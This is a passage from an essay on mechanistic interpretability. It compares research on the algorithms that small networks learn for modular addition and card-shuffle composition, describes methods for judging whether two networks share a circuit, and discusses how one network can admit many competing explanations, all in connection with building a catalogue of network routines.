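According to Zhong and colleagues, the choice of algorithm depends largely on attention. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which ordinary attention can do. Networks that had to attend equally to both numbers used the pizza algorithm, which needs only absolute values, and ReLUs can compute those easily. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and confirmed that the MLP block doubles the angle, but they did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that the block does this by approximating an integral.

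### One algorithm or several?

If two almost identical networks can learn different algorithms for such a simple task, a catalogue might need a huge number of entries. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single one, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Someone adding modulo 15 can therefore work out the sum's remainders for 3 and 5 separately and combine them.

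This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime. But a neuron can still respond to a group of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles, and that group acts roughly like a remainder. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and a few circles leave only one. The theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs. They also replaced the neurons in MLPs of up to four layers with fitted sine waves, and the networks remained fully accurate. Transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer.

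They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures and therefore very different machine code. The name of the abstract algorithm likewise covers both the clock and the pizza, so knowing it isn't enough to predict that a pizza network will have trouble with opposite numbers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that networks learn the clock algorithm at all. They grouped the neurons that use the same circle and examined the shape of each group's activations before the ReLU. In both supposed types of network, two directions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation, and the points filled a disc like the one the pizza algorithm would produce. This was true even of a clock network that Zhong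 and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of networks, the two types were almost indistinguishable on this evidence.

This is a good reason to compare groups of neurons instead of single ones. But Zhong and colleagues had mainly compared output scores and gradients. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85 on a scale where 0 means that the output score for the right answer depends only on the distance between the two numbers, and 1 means that distance has no effect. Both sets of measurements could be correct if the networks start with nearly the same representation and use it differently later.

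Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count a third design as the same. It receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and its activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They reason that the disc is a flattened torus, which is mathematically correct. But software that looked for discs would miss the torus, so a signature would have to allow for the flattening.

### Two accounts of the same shuffling network

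Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two things of one kind into a third. Combining shuffles of five cards is another, because any two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. There are 120 possible shuffles, and a network can learn to predict the result of combining any two.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. Each shuffle can be written as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and this is the clock algorithm.

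A group has several sets of matrices that a network could use. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks from 50 random starts on the five-card task and found that the networks differed in which sets they used, and even in how many. They call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share an underlying principle, and against strong universality, in which networks share specific features and circuits. Under weak universality, a catalogue would need to store a family of related signatures for each routine.

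In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Apart from a simple odd-or-even property, they found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices. They think it works with cosets, which here are sets of shuffles that share a feature, such as putting card 1 in position 5.

Suppose a neuron tests whether card 1 ends up in position 5. It gives the first shuffle a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for moving card 1 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second shuffle moves the card in one of these positions to position 5, and the neuron gives it the negative of that position's value. If the first shuffle puts card 1 in position 2, and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 5, the values are 2 and −2. They add up to zero, so card 1 has reached position 5. If the second shuffle moves the card in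 position 4 to position 5 instead, its value is 2 and the total is 4, so card 1 is somewhere else. A ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs partner neurons with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and position, are enough to identify any shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing 128 networks. Reversing the signs of the values for one shuffle reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing them for both shuffles left it unchanged. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which should remove the problem with negative totals, made the networks' already tiny error much smaller. They argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this last result, and that their own account explains most of the evidence for matrices.

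Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. They found that the network uses a small set of vectors that the matrices rearrange, with at least one neuron for each pair of vectors. This also explains why networks learn one set of matrices much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The preferred set needs only five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

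Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without testing every input. If the account is right, the program can take shortcuts and still give a high guarantee. They ran it on 100 networks that differed only in their random starts. It took about a third as long as testing every input, and it guaranteed nearly 100 per cent accuracy for roughly half the networks and nothing for the rest. Many of the networks it failed on visibly departed from the expected structure, for example by missing pairs of vectors. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a program that translated the coset account better might give higher guarantees.

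The most complete description of this routine fits only about half of the identically trained networks, so a catalogue would also need entries for the variants. The dispute also shows how hard it can be to name a routine correctly, even in networks with one hidden layer that researchers can test on every possible input.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid such disputes by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm before anyone has written it down. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

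Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so their method makes a sample. It changes parts of each network that lie outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then measures how well a linear formula can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks use the same algorithm, an altered version of the first should be no more similar to the first than the second network is. The method makes this comparison in both directions and repeats it n times:

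congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here s is the number of comparisons in which a network was closer to its own altered version. With 100 repetitions there are 200 comparisons. Congruity is 0 if the network is closer to its own altered version in all 200, and 1 if it is closer in exactly half.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Networks from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01 with each other, so the score also seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

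They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect-object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, so an analyst might be able to name a routine in a small model and apply the name to a much larger model in the same family.

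These results are promising, but models in one family have similar designs and training, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The test with RASP programs is better evidence because the researchers knew the algorithms. The method also requires knowing which parts of a network lie outside the circuit, so it can't replace the search for circuits. The researchers' theory implies that activation similarity is less informative when an algorithm is described very abstractly, because very different networks can then implement it. The shared algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose for modular addition might therefore be hard to detect this way.

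Another experiment compared GPT-2's methods for different tasks. The model's method for predicting the next word had a congruity of 0.48 with its method for identifying parts of speech. The score was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, which fits the idea that grammar matters more there. This result suggests where someone might look for a shared routine, but it doesn't identify one.

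### Many explanations for one small network

All these comparisons assume that each network has one correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with a network small enough to check every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

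They first listed the circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of over 45,000 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To check a match, they patched those neurons' activations and compared the output with the algorithm's prediction. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

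These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. It is also easy to find gates that fit XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from a little added noise. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained networks on up to four logic tasks at once, and a language model has far more tasks to do. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

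The same problem seems to occur in language models in a milder form, although nobody can list every circuit in one. Li and Subramani's two scoring methods produced quite different circuits for the same task, and repeated decompositions of one model's weights matched only partly. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If they were, the differences would matter less, because a catalogue could store any of the alternatives.

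### Choosing between explanations

One response is to demand stricter causal tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. The adversarial test that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to their subcomponents moves toward this standard. A catalogue built this way would contain fewer mistakes, but its entries might be much larger, as the explanation of the princess example was, and therefore less likely to recur in full in another network.

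Passing a test also doesn't rule out other explanations that would pass it. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, objects that researchers often report a high score for an explanation without stating the assumptions under which it would be the only explanation. For example, Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a shuffling network that could not have been using the coset method, and still got results in the same direction. A catalogue entry should therefore record which alternative explanations its tests could have ruled out.

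Another response is to prefer the shortest explanation. Wu and colleagues do this in a principled way in their accuracy guarantees, crediting an explanation only if it shortens the proof. But length can't always decide between explanations, and the two descriptions of XOR are about equally short. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network turns one minimal explanation into another, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. This isn't a problem for a catalogue if the two explanations differ only in which neurons do which job, because they can share an entry, just as one signature covers a library function wherever it appears in a binary.

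The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Reverse engineers also accept some ambiguity. FLIRT can't distinguish `remove` from `unlink`, and a decompiled program can be useful even if it differs from the original source.

This option suits people who mainly want to predict or change what a network does. For them, a catalogue entry could work like the documentation of a library function, which describes what the function does but not necessarily how. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses would still need evidence that rules out the alternatives. Even a practical entry would have to include the exceptions. The clock and pizza algorithms could share an entry under "modular addition", but it would need a warning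 that the pizza algorithm is unreliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite.
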